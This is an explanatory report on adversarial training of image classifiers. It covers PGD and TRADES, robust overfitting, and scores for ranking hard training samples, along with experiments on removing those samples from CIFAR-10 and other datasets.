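# Data profiling for adversarial training: how problematic training samples are identified and how they affect robustness

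## What is adversarial training, and which training samples are problematic for it?

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by training it on images that an attack algorithm has just altered to mislead it. It is among the strongest known defences against such attacks, but it is slow, and the robustness it produces tends to decay if training runs too long. Researchers who use data profiling suspect that particular training samples cause part of these problems. They score individual samples to find those that leave the classifier easier to fool, and could then remove them, relabel them or give them less weight.

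The phrase "data profiling for adversarial training" comes from a paper that Dong, Liu and Shang posted in February 2021 as *Data Profiling for Adversarial Training: On the Ruin of Problematic Data* and later retitled *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within a small allowed range so that a model misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added an invisible pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints both images. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with higher stakes,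 in which small changes to a stop sign can make a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value from 0 to 255. Most of the experiments on this topic set ε to 8/255, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight units up or down, about 3% of the range. However, the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 pixel image at once.

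Most of the evidence comes from four datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of photographs but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, with 200 classes and images 64 pixels on a side.

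### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form. For a finite training set it reads:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th training image, yᵢ is its label, and f is the classifier, with parameters θ, the adjustable numbers in the network. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. It is normally the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to yᵢ. This loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. The perturbation δ has one entry for each colour value, and every entry must lie between −ε and +ε.

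In the formula, the attacker first picks the δ that maximizes the loss for each image. Training then adjusts θ to minimize the sum of these worst-case losses. Each adjustment to the network can change which δ is worst, so the attack has to be run again on each batch of images. If the label yᵢ is wrong, this trains the network to give the wrong answer for the image and for every altered version within the budget.

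Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it in small steps. The attack starts from a random δ inside the budget and computes the gradient of the loss, which tells for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any change that has left the budget:

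new δ = clip(δ + α · sign(gradient), from −ε to +ε)

If an input value is 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8/255 and a step size α of 2/255, the attacker can change it to anything from 92 to 108. If the random start sets the perturbation δ to +5, the value begins at 105. Each step depends only on the sign of the gradient, not its size, so a positive gradient moves the value to 107 and a negative one moves it to 103. If the gradient is positive for two steps in a row, the second step would take δ from +7 to +9, but clipping brings it back to +8, and the value stops at 108. Ten steps add up to 20 units, which is enough to cross the whole 16-unit interval. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses ten steps of this size as its standard setting.

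To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Adversarial training that uses this attack is called PGD training. Their best CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

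### Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and TRADES

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged.

Accuracy and robustness can conflict. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) splits the robust error into the standard error plus a "boundary error", the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The paper gives a toy example in which the true class alternates every ε units along a line. A perfect classifier has no standard error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push every point across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is less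 accurate but more robust, since both its standard error and its robust error are 50%.

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from this split, minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

where the ordinary loss on the unaltered image comes first, followed by a penalty for predictions that change under attack. In the version that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out, the penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of class probabilities departs from another. The weight 1/λ sets the balance. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD climbed from 26.5% to 50.6% and standard accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, standard accuracy hardly moved.

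The TRADES penalty does not contain the label y, so a wrong label affects TRADES only through the ordinary loss. In PGD training, a wrong label also affects how the attack perturbs the input.

### Why the choice of attack matters

Robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack, because a weak attack fails on some images where a stronger one would succeed. PGD takes little compute and often works well, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant can cause this failure and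 make the network look robust, even though its answers stay the same.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling. FAB searches for a small change that moves the image across the decision boundary. Square Attack uses random search on the model's outputs, without gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

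Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack and by 2022 covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

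For plain PGD training, the gap is moderate. Dong and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of one such network as 52.07% under ten-step PGD and 48.12% under AutoAttack. The gap is still large enough to make a claimed gain of a point or two doubtful if it was measured only with PGD.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a model less robust if it continues for too long. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, longer training usually improves accuracy on new images or at least keeps it steady, so people commonly train for as long as they can. Their schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) after 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, and again after 150. Robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked shortly after the first cut and then fell, while the fit to the training images kept improving. They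 named this fall robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table converts their error rates under PGD into accuracies.

| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

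The ImageNet figure fluctuated by about nine points at the end of training, so the size of that fall is uncertain. Robust accuracy also fell with TRADES, from 55.9% to 49.4% in their reproduction.

The simple remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from its best epoch and discarding later ones. Choosing that epoch fairly requires images outside both the training and test sets. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this, and the network they picked reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the best network they could have picked using the test results. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the published result of TRADES. Other standard remedies, such as penalizing large parameters or masking out patches of the images, did no better on their own. Only early stopping combined with many extra images, which a classifier had labelled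 automatically, gave a clear further gain.

Early stopping avoids the damage but does not explain why it occurs. Making the network larger raised robust accuracy, but accuracy still fell after its peak. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there are networks that fit adversarial training data almost perfectly and still do well under attack on new data, so a close fit is not necessarily harmful in principle. The proof requires conditions on the quality of the data, the separation between classes and the size of the perturbation, which individual samples in a real training set may not meet.

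### Four kinds of problematic sample

In this report, a problematic sample is any training sample suspected of lowering robustness. The term covers at least four kinds of sample.

A training sample may have the wrong label, as when a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog". This mismatch between given and true labels is called label noise, and Xiong and colleagues list it among the properties of data that affect robust accuracy.

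Other samples are ambiguous. For example, a blurred, 32-pixel-wide picture of a brown four-legged animal could show a deer or a horse. The label may well be right, but the picture contains little evidence for it, and changing each colour value by eight units can remove that evidence.

A sample can also be clear to a person and correctly labelled but still atypical, such as an aeroplane seen from directly below in a class where nearly every other aeroplane appears from the side. The network has few similar images to learn from.

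Finally, someone may have tampered with the image before training, for instance by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a ship. This is called poisoning, and it differs from the attacks described so far, which target finished models. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reports a pattern that makes adversarial training ineffective across several datasets and network designs, and proposes using it to protect people's photographs from face recognition.

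These four kinds of sample need different treatment. A wrong label needs correcting, while an atypical image with a correct label may be the only example of its type and worth keeping. A score computed from how a network behaves on each sample may flag all four without distinguishing them, because it shows only that the network had trouble with a sample, not why.

### The puzzle of the hard samples

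Dong and colleagues ranked samples by learning stability, the fraction of training epochs at which the network classifies a sample correctly under attack. The CIFAR-10 images with the lowest stability looked ambiguous to them, and some did not fit their labels well. They concluded that these images were "not simply label noise" and pointed out that wrong labels make up only a small fraction of the standard datasets.

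They then split the CIFAR-10 training set into a hard half and an easy half with the same balance of classes, and trained on each separately. With standard training, the hard half gave higher standard accuracy. This fits the long-standing practice in machine learning of seeking out hard examples because models learn the most from them. With adversarial training, however, the easy half gave the more robust network, with almost no robust overfitting. In their experiments, removing the hardest samples from the full set reduced robustness only slightly and sometimes increased it.

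So the same images seemed to be valuable for standard training but useless or harmful for adversarial training. Dong and colleagues call them "low-quality" samples, though they acknowledge that the label applies only to adversarial training. They removed these samples to study their effect, and they warn against treating removal as a competing defence because it lowers standard accuracy.

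## How are hard samples identified before training?

To find the hard samples in a dataset, researchers first train a network on all of it and record how the network does on each image. They keep the record and normally throw the network away. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run adversarial training on the full training set.
2. In every epoch, record for each image whether the network classifies the attacked version correctly, or how large the loss is.
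3. At the end of the run, turn each image's record into a single number, its score.
4. Repeat the run from different random starting parameters, rank the images by score in each run, and average each image's ranks.
5. Decide what to do with the hardest images, then start the real training afresh.

Recording adds almost no work because adversarial training already attacks every image in every epoch, so the program only has to store one more number per image. The added computation comes from the extra training runs. The fresh start in step 5 is needed for a fair test because the profiled network has already learned from the images that the researchers may want to leave out.

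### Learning stability

The score that Dong and colleagues use, learning stability, has the formula

s(x) = (1/T) × (number of epochs t, from 1 to T, in which f_t(x + δ) = y)

Here T is the number of epochs, f_t is the network at epoch t, and x, y and δ are the image, its label and the perturbation, as before. The score is 0 if the network never classifies the attacked image correctly and 1 if it always does, so a low score marks a hard sample. The score will usually also be low if y is wrong, because a network that correctly identifies what the image shows will predict a different label.

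Suppose a ten-epoch run produces the following record for three images, where 1 means a correct answer under attack and 0 means a wrong one.

| Image | Epochs 1 to 10 | Correct | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, side view | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Dog | 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Blurred deer | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

Suppose the run continues for ten more epochs. By then the network fits most of the training set, and over those epochs it classifies the ship correctly ten times, the dog nine times and the deer eight times. The scores rise to 19/20 = 0.95 for the ship, 14/20 = 0.70 for the dog and 10/20 = 0.50 for the deer. The order of the three images is the same, but the deer now has the score that the dog had after ten epochs. A rule such as "remove everything below 0.4" would remove the deer after ten epochs and nothing after twenty.

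Dong and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The distribution of learning stability shifted greatly with the length of training, because a network that trains for long enough fits all its training images. They therefore use only the ranking of images by stability and ignore the values.

### The original recipe and its cost

To rank CIFAR-10 images, Dong and colleagues trained a pre-activation ResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer image classifier, ten times with ten-step PGD. Each run lasted 160 epochs, with the learning rate divided by ten after epoch 80 and again after epoch 120. They then averaged each image's ten ranks.

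The averaged ranks had about 1,600 distinct values for 50,000 images, so an average of about 30 images shared each value. This was precise enough for the experiments, which split the training set into at most ten groups. Between neighbouring groups, ties affected only about 0.6% of the images. A strict order of all 50,000 images would require more runs.

Ten runs of 160 epochs add 1,600 epochs of adversarial training before the real training begins, so the whole project takes eleven times as long as training once. Each epoch is slow because the network runs forwards and backwards ten times to build the ten-step PGD attack and once more to update the parameters. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 47 hours on a single graphics card with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10.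 At that speed, the ten runs would take about 16 days on one card, or under two days on ten cards, since the runs are independent.

Lee and colleagues score the images during the training run that they intend to keep, so they don't need a separate run for scoring. They collect the record for the first 90 epochs, then treat the hard images differently for the rest of the run. They used the scores to soften the labels of hard images and measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack designed to be efficient. A PGD-trained network reached 51.8% without softening, 53.3% with scores from 10 epochs, and 54.0% with scores from 90. Part of the difference between 10 and 90 epochs may come from how early the softening began, because robust accuracy was 53.7% when they applied the 90-epoch scores from the start of training. A 10-epoch record therefore seems to capture most of the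 useful ranking of images by difficulty, at least for softening labels.

### Scores based on the loss

Learning stability treats a narrow miss and a confident error alike. The score that Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, propose distinguishes between them, because it uses the size of the loss. They average the loss on the attacked version of each image over all epochs, which gives L̄(x), and define

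d(x) = P(L̄(x) < L̄(x̃)) + ½ · P(L̄(x) = L̄(x̃))

where x̃ is an image drawn at random from the same training set. In words, d(x) is the share of the training set with a higher average loss than x, and ties count half.

If five images have average losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1.3 and 2.1, their scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hardest image scores 0.1 rather than 0 because the random draw may pick the image itself, which counts as a tie. This effect is negligible in a set of 50,000 images. Although the formula is called a difficulty function, the hardest images score near 0 and the easiest near 1.

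Because d(x) is a rank, its values are comparable between short and long runs. Ranking also makes it simple to divide the training set into groups. Liu and colleagues use ten, from the hardest (d(x) below 0.1) to the easiest (d(x) of at least 0.9). In CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they found that the easiest images of each class closely resembled one another, while the hardest were far more varied and some were ambiguous or mislabeled.

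A few very bad epochs can dominate the average loss. The cross-entropy loss is 0.7 when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 when the probability is 0.001. Lee and colleagues prefer to count errors because they consider the count less sensitive to the scale and variance of the network's outputs at different points in training.

Their own score is the accumulated 0–1 loss, which adds one for every epoch in which the network misclassifies the image:

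a(x) = number of epochs t, from 1 to 90, in which f_t(x) ≠ y

A high value marks a hard sample. The measure is learning stability with the scale reversed and two other changes. Lee and colleagues test the network on the unaltered image, because the attacked version varies with the training method and the epoch. They also stop at epoch 90, ten epochs before the first cut in the learning rate, because the network starts to fit the hard images after that cut. In the 160-epoch runs of Dong and colleagues, half of the record comes from after the first cut, when the network can classify hard images correctly in many epochs.

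### Scores based on a single network or a single epoch

Dong and colleagues tested three other scores in an appendix. Two of them use the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy, so computing them doesn't require a record of the whole training run.

One measure of a sample's difficulty is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class when it sees the unaltered image. A low probability marks a hard sample. Dong and colleagues used this probability instead of splitting images into correctly and incorrectly classified ones because the share of misclassified images varies a lot with the training settings.

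The other is the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer:

ρ(x) = the smallest ε for which some δ within the budget gives f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction approximates the image's distance from the decision boundary, and a small value marks a hard sample. Finding the true minimum for a deep network is computationally intractable, so Dong and colleagues searched with an iterative gradient attack with steps of 1/255. The result is an upper bound, since the attack may miss a smaller perturbation. Under this definition, an image that the network misclassifies with great confidence would count as easy, because it lies far from the boundary on the wrong side. The score therefore makes most sense for images that the network classifies correctly.

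The remaining score is the first epoch in which the network classifies the attacked image correctly, with a late epoch indicating a hard sample. In the example above, this is epoch 2 for the ship, 4 for the dog and 9 for the deer. The score relies on the fact that, in standard training, deep networks tend to learn the images of a dataset in a similar order even when their designs and starting parameters differ. Dong and colleagues found that this also holds under attack. The score's weakness is that a single lucky classification determines its value.

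All three correlated with the ranking by learning stability. Dong and colleagues preferred learning stability mainly because it was more consistent between training settings.

### Scores borrowed from standard training

Some scores designed to shrink datasets for standard training are also used in robustness research. *Data Pruning* (Freese and Theunissen, 2026) gives the formulas for two popular ones.

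EL2N, short for "error L2-norm", measures how far the network's probabilities are from the label early in training:

EL2N(x) = average of ‖p(x) − y‖₂ over several networks

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities, and y is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. If a network gives the labelled class 0.7 and two other classes 0.2 and 0.1, the error vector p(x) − y is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and its length is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.37. A network that is certain of a wrong class has the largest possible error, √2 ≈ 1.41. Samples with high errors are considered hard. Freese and Theunissen measured the error after 20 epochs and averaged it over ten networks.

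The forgetting score counts how often the network classifies an image correctly in one epoch and incorrectly in the next. A high score marks a hard sample, and an image that the network never classifies correctly gets an infinite score. In the ten-epoch example, the network forgets the dog twice, after epochs 4 and 7. It never forgets the ship, and it learns the blurred deer late but never forgets it either. The deer therefore counts as being as easy as the ship, although the deer has the lowest learning stability of the three.

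The consistency score, or C-score, concerns images that the network has not trained on. It is the expected accuracy on an image over many networks, each trained on a different part of the dataset that leaves this image out:

C(x) = average over subsets D′ without x of [1 if f_D′(x) = y, otherwise 0]

A low C-score marks a hard sample, because a network does not learn to predict that sample's label from the rest of the dataset. Computing C-scores takes a lot of compute, since each subset needs its own network, but others can download the scores once someone has published them. Lee and colleagues downloaded C-scores that came from standard training.

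Since a high number means "hard" for some scores and "easy" for others, the table lists the directions.

| Score | Image shown to the network | Value for a hard sample |
|---|---|---|
| Learning stability, s(x) | Attacked | Low |
| Rank of average loss, d(x) | Attacked | Near 0 |
| Probability of the labelled class | Unaltered | Low |
| Smallest perturbation, ρ(x) | Attacked with growing strength | Small |
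| First epoch learned | Attacked | Late |
| Accumulated 0–1 loss, a(x) | Unaltered | High |
| EL2N | Unaltered, in its usual form | High |
| Forgetting score | Unaltered, in its usual form | High or infinite |
| C-score | Unaltered, left out of training | Low |

The direction of a quality ranking can change even within a paper. Dong and colleagues remove images "in an ascending order of data quality", starting with the worst, but in their appendix a high quality rank means a low-quality image.

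### How far do the rankings agree?

A ranking is useful for the real training only if it does not depend too much on the network that produced it. Dong and colleagues compared rankings by learning stability across different random starting parameters, training lengths, network designs and training methods. The methods were PGD, TRADES and MART, a relative of TRADES that gives more weight to images the network classifies with low confidence. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and judged the rankings consistent throughout. They concluded that learning stability reflects an intrinsic hardness of each image relative to the others.

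A separate research group, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), reports a similar result for the loss in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They ran PGD training twice with the same network design but different random seeds, and compared the loss of all training images under attack. Kendall's rank coefficient between the two networks was 0.85, which means the networks agree on which of two randomly chosen images is harder about 92.5% of the time. The result was similar for two different network designs. Liu and colleagues also report that network design and training length hardly affect d(x).

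These figures describe the whole training set, most of which would be kept. Two rankings can be very similar overall and still differ on which 2,500 images are the hardest 5%. This is one reason to average over several runs.

The method used to train the scoring network can also matter more than the overall agreement suggests. When Lee and colleagues trained with MART and softened labels according to MART's own difficulty scores, robust accuracy rose from 52.2% to 52.8%, compared with 53.2% when the scores came from a TRADES network. They suspect that MART's weighting of images by difficulty distorts its scores.

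Lee and colleagues also compared four scores by removing the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 according to each and training with TRADES on the rest. Robust accuracy was 54.08% without any removal. After removal, it was 54.25% with the C-score, 54.28% with EL2N, 54.45% with the cross-entropy loss and 54.64% with accumulated 0–1 loss. Chance variation between training runs could explain at least some of these small differences. The gains were larger with softened labels and PGD training, at 0.9 points with the cross-entropy loss, 1.1 with the C-score, 1.6 with EL2N and 2.2 with 0–1 loss. Removing samples by C-score helped even though those scores came from networks trained without attacks, so some of what makes an image hard for adversarial training also makes it hard for standard training.

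Whether images are ranked across the whole dataset or within each class can matter as much as the score. Some classes are harder than others, and in CIFAR-10 Lee and colleagues count birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs as the hard ones. Ranking all 50,000 images together will flag mostly these animals. Liu and colleagues instead took the same number of images from each class when they built their hard and easy subsets, as did Dong and colleagues when they split CIFAR-10 into halves. This keeps the classes balanced, but it also flags some aeroplanes and ships that are not especially hard for the dataset as a whole. When Lee and colleagues repeated the 10% removal with 500 images from each class, robust accuracy stayed between 53.97% and 54.22% whichever score they used, hardly different from accuracy with no removal.

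### The missing cut-off

No score has a natural cut-off between hard and normal images. Liu and colleagues' d(x) is a rank, which makes their ten groups equal in size, so the boundary at 0.1 has no special meaning. Lee and colleagues searched for a cut-off on CIFAR-10 by trial and error. Removing more of the hardest images helped up to about 20%, after which the benefit shrank, and this turning point moved when they changed the perturbation budget. They conclude that finding the best threshold in general is intractable.

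The budget matters because attacks make hard images harder by a larger amount than easy ones. Lee and colleagues prove this for a simple linear classifier with two classes. They measure difficulty by the size of the loss gradient, which determines how strongly an image pulls on the parameters. Apart from a factor for the size of the input, this is

1 − σ(d), with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

for a correctly classified image at distance d from the decision boundary. An attack with budget ε shortens the distance to d − ε. Take a hard image at distance 1, an easy one at distance 5 and a budget of 0.8. The attack raises the value for the hard image from 0.27 to 0.45, and for the easy image only from 0.007 to 0.015.

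Real networks behaved the same way. Lee and colleagues trained with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and compared the EL2N scores of the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest images. The average score for the hard images rose markedly with the budget, while the average for the easy ones barely changed.

In the linear model, a larger attack budget does not change the order of the images, because the attack shifts them all by the same distance. A ranking made at one budget might therefore remain valid at another, even though a cut-off does not. Liu and colleagues more cautiously compute d(x) separately for each type of attack.

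### Redundant and contradictory samples

A more basic problem is that an image's value for training depends on which other images are in the dataset. Freese and Theunissen demonstrated this for standard training in a June 2026 preprint that followed a 2025 conference version. They ranked samples by EL2N and by the forgetting score, removed progressively more of them, and retrained three networks at each stage. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset with ten classes of random points.

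They removed the easiest samples first, as is usual in work on standard training. About 40% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of MNIST could be removed with a negligible loss of accuracy. Most of this was due to redundancy in the datasets, because removing the same share at random gave an accuracy only about two percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, with a smaller difference on MNIST.

When Freese and Theunissen removed nearly all the samples, the result reversed. Networks trained on the few samples with the highest scores, supposedly the most important ones, did worse than networks trained on a few random samples, and even worse than networks trained on the samples with the lowest scores. They explain this by redundancy. A typical picture of a ship adds little to a dataset with thousands of similar ones, but if the ranking removes all of those first, the network has no typical ship to learn from. They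 suggest that a very small training set needs a mixture of easy and hard samples.

When 30% of the training samples were given a random wrong label, both scores ranked most of these samples among the hardest. Removing easy samples first therefore increased the share of wrong labels in the remaining data, and accuracy collapsed. When the samples with the highest EL2N scores were removed first instead, accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came close to that of an ideal ranking that discards all the mislabeled samples first. So a high score can belong to a valuable sample or a harmful one, and the proportion of each depends on how clean the dataset is.

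When some samples were given wrong labels, the samples that kept their correct labels mostly kept their relative positions in the ranking. Among the mislabeled samples, those that had been very hard before tended to look somewhat easier afterwards, possibly because an ambiguous picture conflicts with a random label less than a clear one does.

Freese and Theunissen did not use adversarial training, and they point out that artificial label errors are simpler than the varied problems in real data, so their percentages may not apply to robust models. The dependence between samples should still affect any score from a training run on the full dataset, so someone who removes a large share of the images would, strictly speaking, have to score the remaining ones again.

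All the scores above measure how hard an image is to learn, not whether it lowers robustness. Lee and colleagues describe measures that would address this effect directly. One compares how much including an image in standard training changes standard accuracy with how much including it in adversarial training changes robust accuracy. An image that raises standard accuracy and lowers robust accuracy would get a high value. Computing this exactly would require training with and without each image. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, at 47 hours per adversarial run, this would take one graphics card about 268 years, so Lee and colleagues use accumulated 0–1 loss as a substitute.

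## What happens to accuracy when hard samples are removed?

Removing the hardest images from adversarial training usually leaves robust accuracy about the same or raises it by a point or two, while standard accuracy usually falls. The main evidence comes from Dong and colleagues, who removed images before training began, and Lee and colleagues, who mostly removed them near the end.

### Removing the hardest images before training

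A smaller training set normally gives a worse classifier, so Dong and colleagues had to separate the effect of removing hard images from the effect of having fewer images. From each training set, they removed either the hardest images first, following their ranking by learning stability, or the same number of images at random. Each time, they trained a new network from scratch on the remaining images and tested it with AutoAttack. Any difference between two networks trained on the same number of images comes from the choice of images or from chance.

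When Dong and colleagues removed the hardest 40% of CIFAR-10 (20,000 of its 50,000 training images), 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained with PGD lost less than one percentage point of robust accuracy. Removing images at random did more harm. In an experiment they ran five times, removing a random 20% of CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy under every attack they tried.

The table shows how removing the hardest 20% of training samples affected the accuracy of a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The budget in the second column applies only to training, because the test attack always had a budget of 8/255.

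| Training method | Training budget | Hardest images removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | None | 83.92% | 48.12% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 20% | 82.26% | 48.24% |
| PGD | 12/255 | None | 76.08% | 48.95% |
| PGD | 12/255 | 20% | 77.85% | 49.22% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | None | 81.73% | 48.18% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 20% | 78.16% | 49.35% |
| TRADES | 12/255 | None | 76.56% | 45.40% |
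| TRADES | 12/255 | 20% | 73.53% | 46.85% |

Robust accuracy rose in all four comparisons, but the gains with PGD training are tiny. A gain of 0.12 points is 12 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. At an accuracy of 48%, the size of the test set alone gives each figure a standard error of about half a point. The error in the difference between two networks is smaller, because both are tested on the same images, but two training runs on identical data would also differ somewhat. Dong and colleagues give no repeat runs or confidence intervals for these figures.

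The TRADES gains of 1.17 and 1.45 points are more convincing, although the baseline for the first is uncertain. The paper reports the robust accuracy of TRADES on the full training set as 48.18% in one place and 48.58% in another. With the higher figure, the first gain would be 0.77 points.

The five repeated runs of PGD training on all of CIFAR-10 and on the easiest 80% give a better idea of the noise. The full set had no clear advantage under Square Attack or under RayS, an attack that uses only the network's final answers, because the average difference was smaller than the standard deviation. Under AutoAttack, the full set if anything did slightly worse. It is fairly safe to conclude that the hardest 20% added no measurable robustness to this network, but the runs don't establish that these samples harmed it.

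Another weakness is that Dong and colleagues report the best robustness each network reached at any point in training, and describe no separate validation images for choosing the epoch. If they chose it by test results, every figure in the table is a little too high. Rice and colleagues found that choosing by test results added about 0.2 points for their own network. The bias is probably about the same with and without removal, but it is as large as the gains from removal with PGD training.

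Removing hard samples also raised standard accuracy by 1.77 points in one comparison, PGD training at 12/255. Dong and colleagues argue that images are harder to learn under a larger perturbation, and they found that removal improved robustness more at larger training budgets. Difficulty fitting the hardest images at 12/255 may make a network classify ordinary images worse, so removing the hard ones could improve both standard and robust accuracy. However, removal lowered standard accuracy by three points for TRADES at the same budget, so this may not hold in general.

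Dong and colleagues also suggest that TRADES already works somewhat like removing hard samples. Because its penalty ignores the label, TRADES pushes the network less strongly to fit a hard image's label. If so, removal should help TRADES less than it helps PGD training, but in the table it helps TRADES more.

### Removing them late in training

Lee and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) removed the images at a different time. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on all of CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, then removed some images and trained on the rest until epoch 110, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105. The network therefore learned from the hard images for 90 epochs and trained without them only in the last stage, when the low learning rate lets it fit its training images most closely.

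For comparison, another run left out the same number of easy images. The experiments used PGD training with a budget of 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack.

| Images removed at epoch 90 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points and lowered standard accuracy by 2.49. Removing the easiest lowered robust accuracy by 2.09 points and barely changed standard accuracy. The network apparently needs many of the easy images to keep its answers stable under attack, even though they seem the most redundant because it classifies them correctly anyway.

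The gain of 1.56 points is much larger than the 0.12 points that Dong and colleagues found after removing the same share of the same dataset, also with PGD training. The timing of the removal could explain the difference. If hard images help early in training and hurt later, removing them at epoch 90 would keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm. But the experiments also differ in the difficulty score, the training schedule and the network. The larger network makes the result more surprising, since Dong and colleagues found that removal helps larger networks less.

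Lee and colleagues also excluded the hardest 5,000 images from the start of training. Robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 46.07% to 48.81% with PGD training and from 46.69% to 48.78% with TRADES, while standard accuracy fell by 0.83 and 0.12 points, respectively. The gains look large partly because robust overfitting had lowered accuracy on the full set by the end of training. Lee and colleagues reported the late removals at the best epoch instead, so the results don't show whether early or late removal works better.

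### Other datasets and smaller budgets

Lee and colleagues repeated the late removal of the hardest 10% on three other datasets. One was STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images in ten classes. They shrank these images to 64×64 pixels. The table gives the changes in percentage points compared with training on the full set.

| Dataset | Budget | PGD, standard | PGD, robust | TRADES, standard | TRADES, robust |
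|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | −0.75 | +0.76 | −1.59 | +0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | −0.60 | +0.69 | −0.17 | +0.96 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | −0.28 | +5.67 | −0.30 | +0.33 |
| STL-10 | 8/255 | −0.20 | +0.03 | −1.01 | +1.75 |
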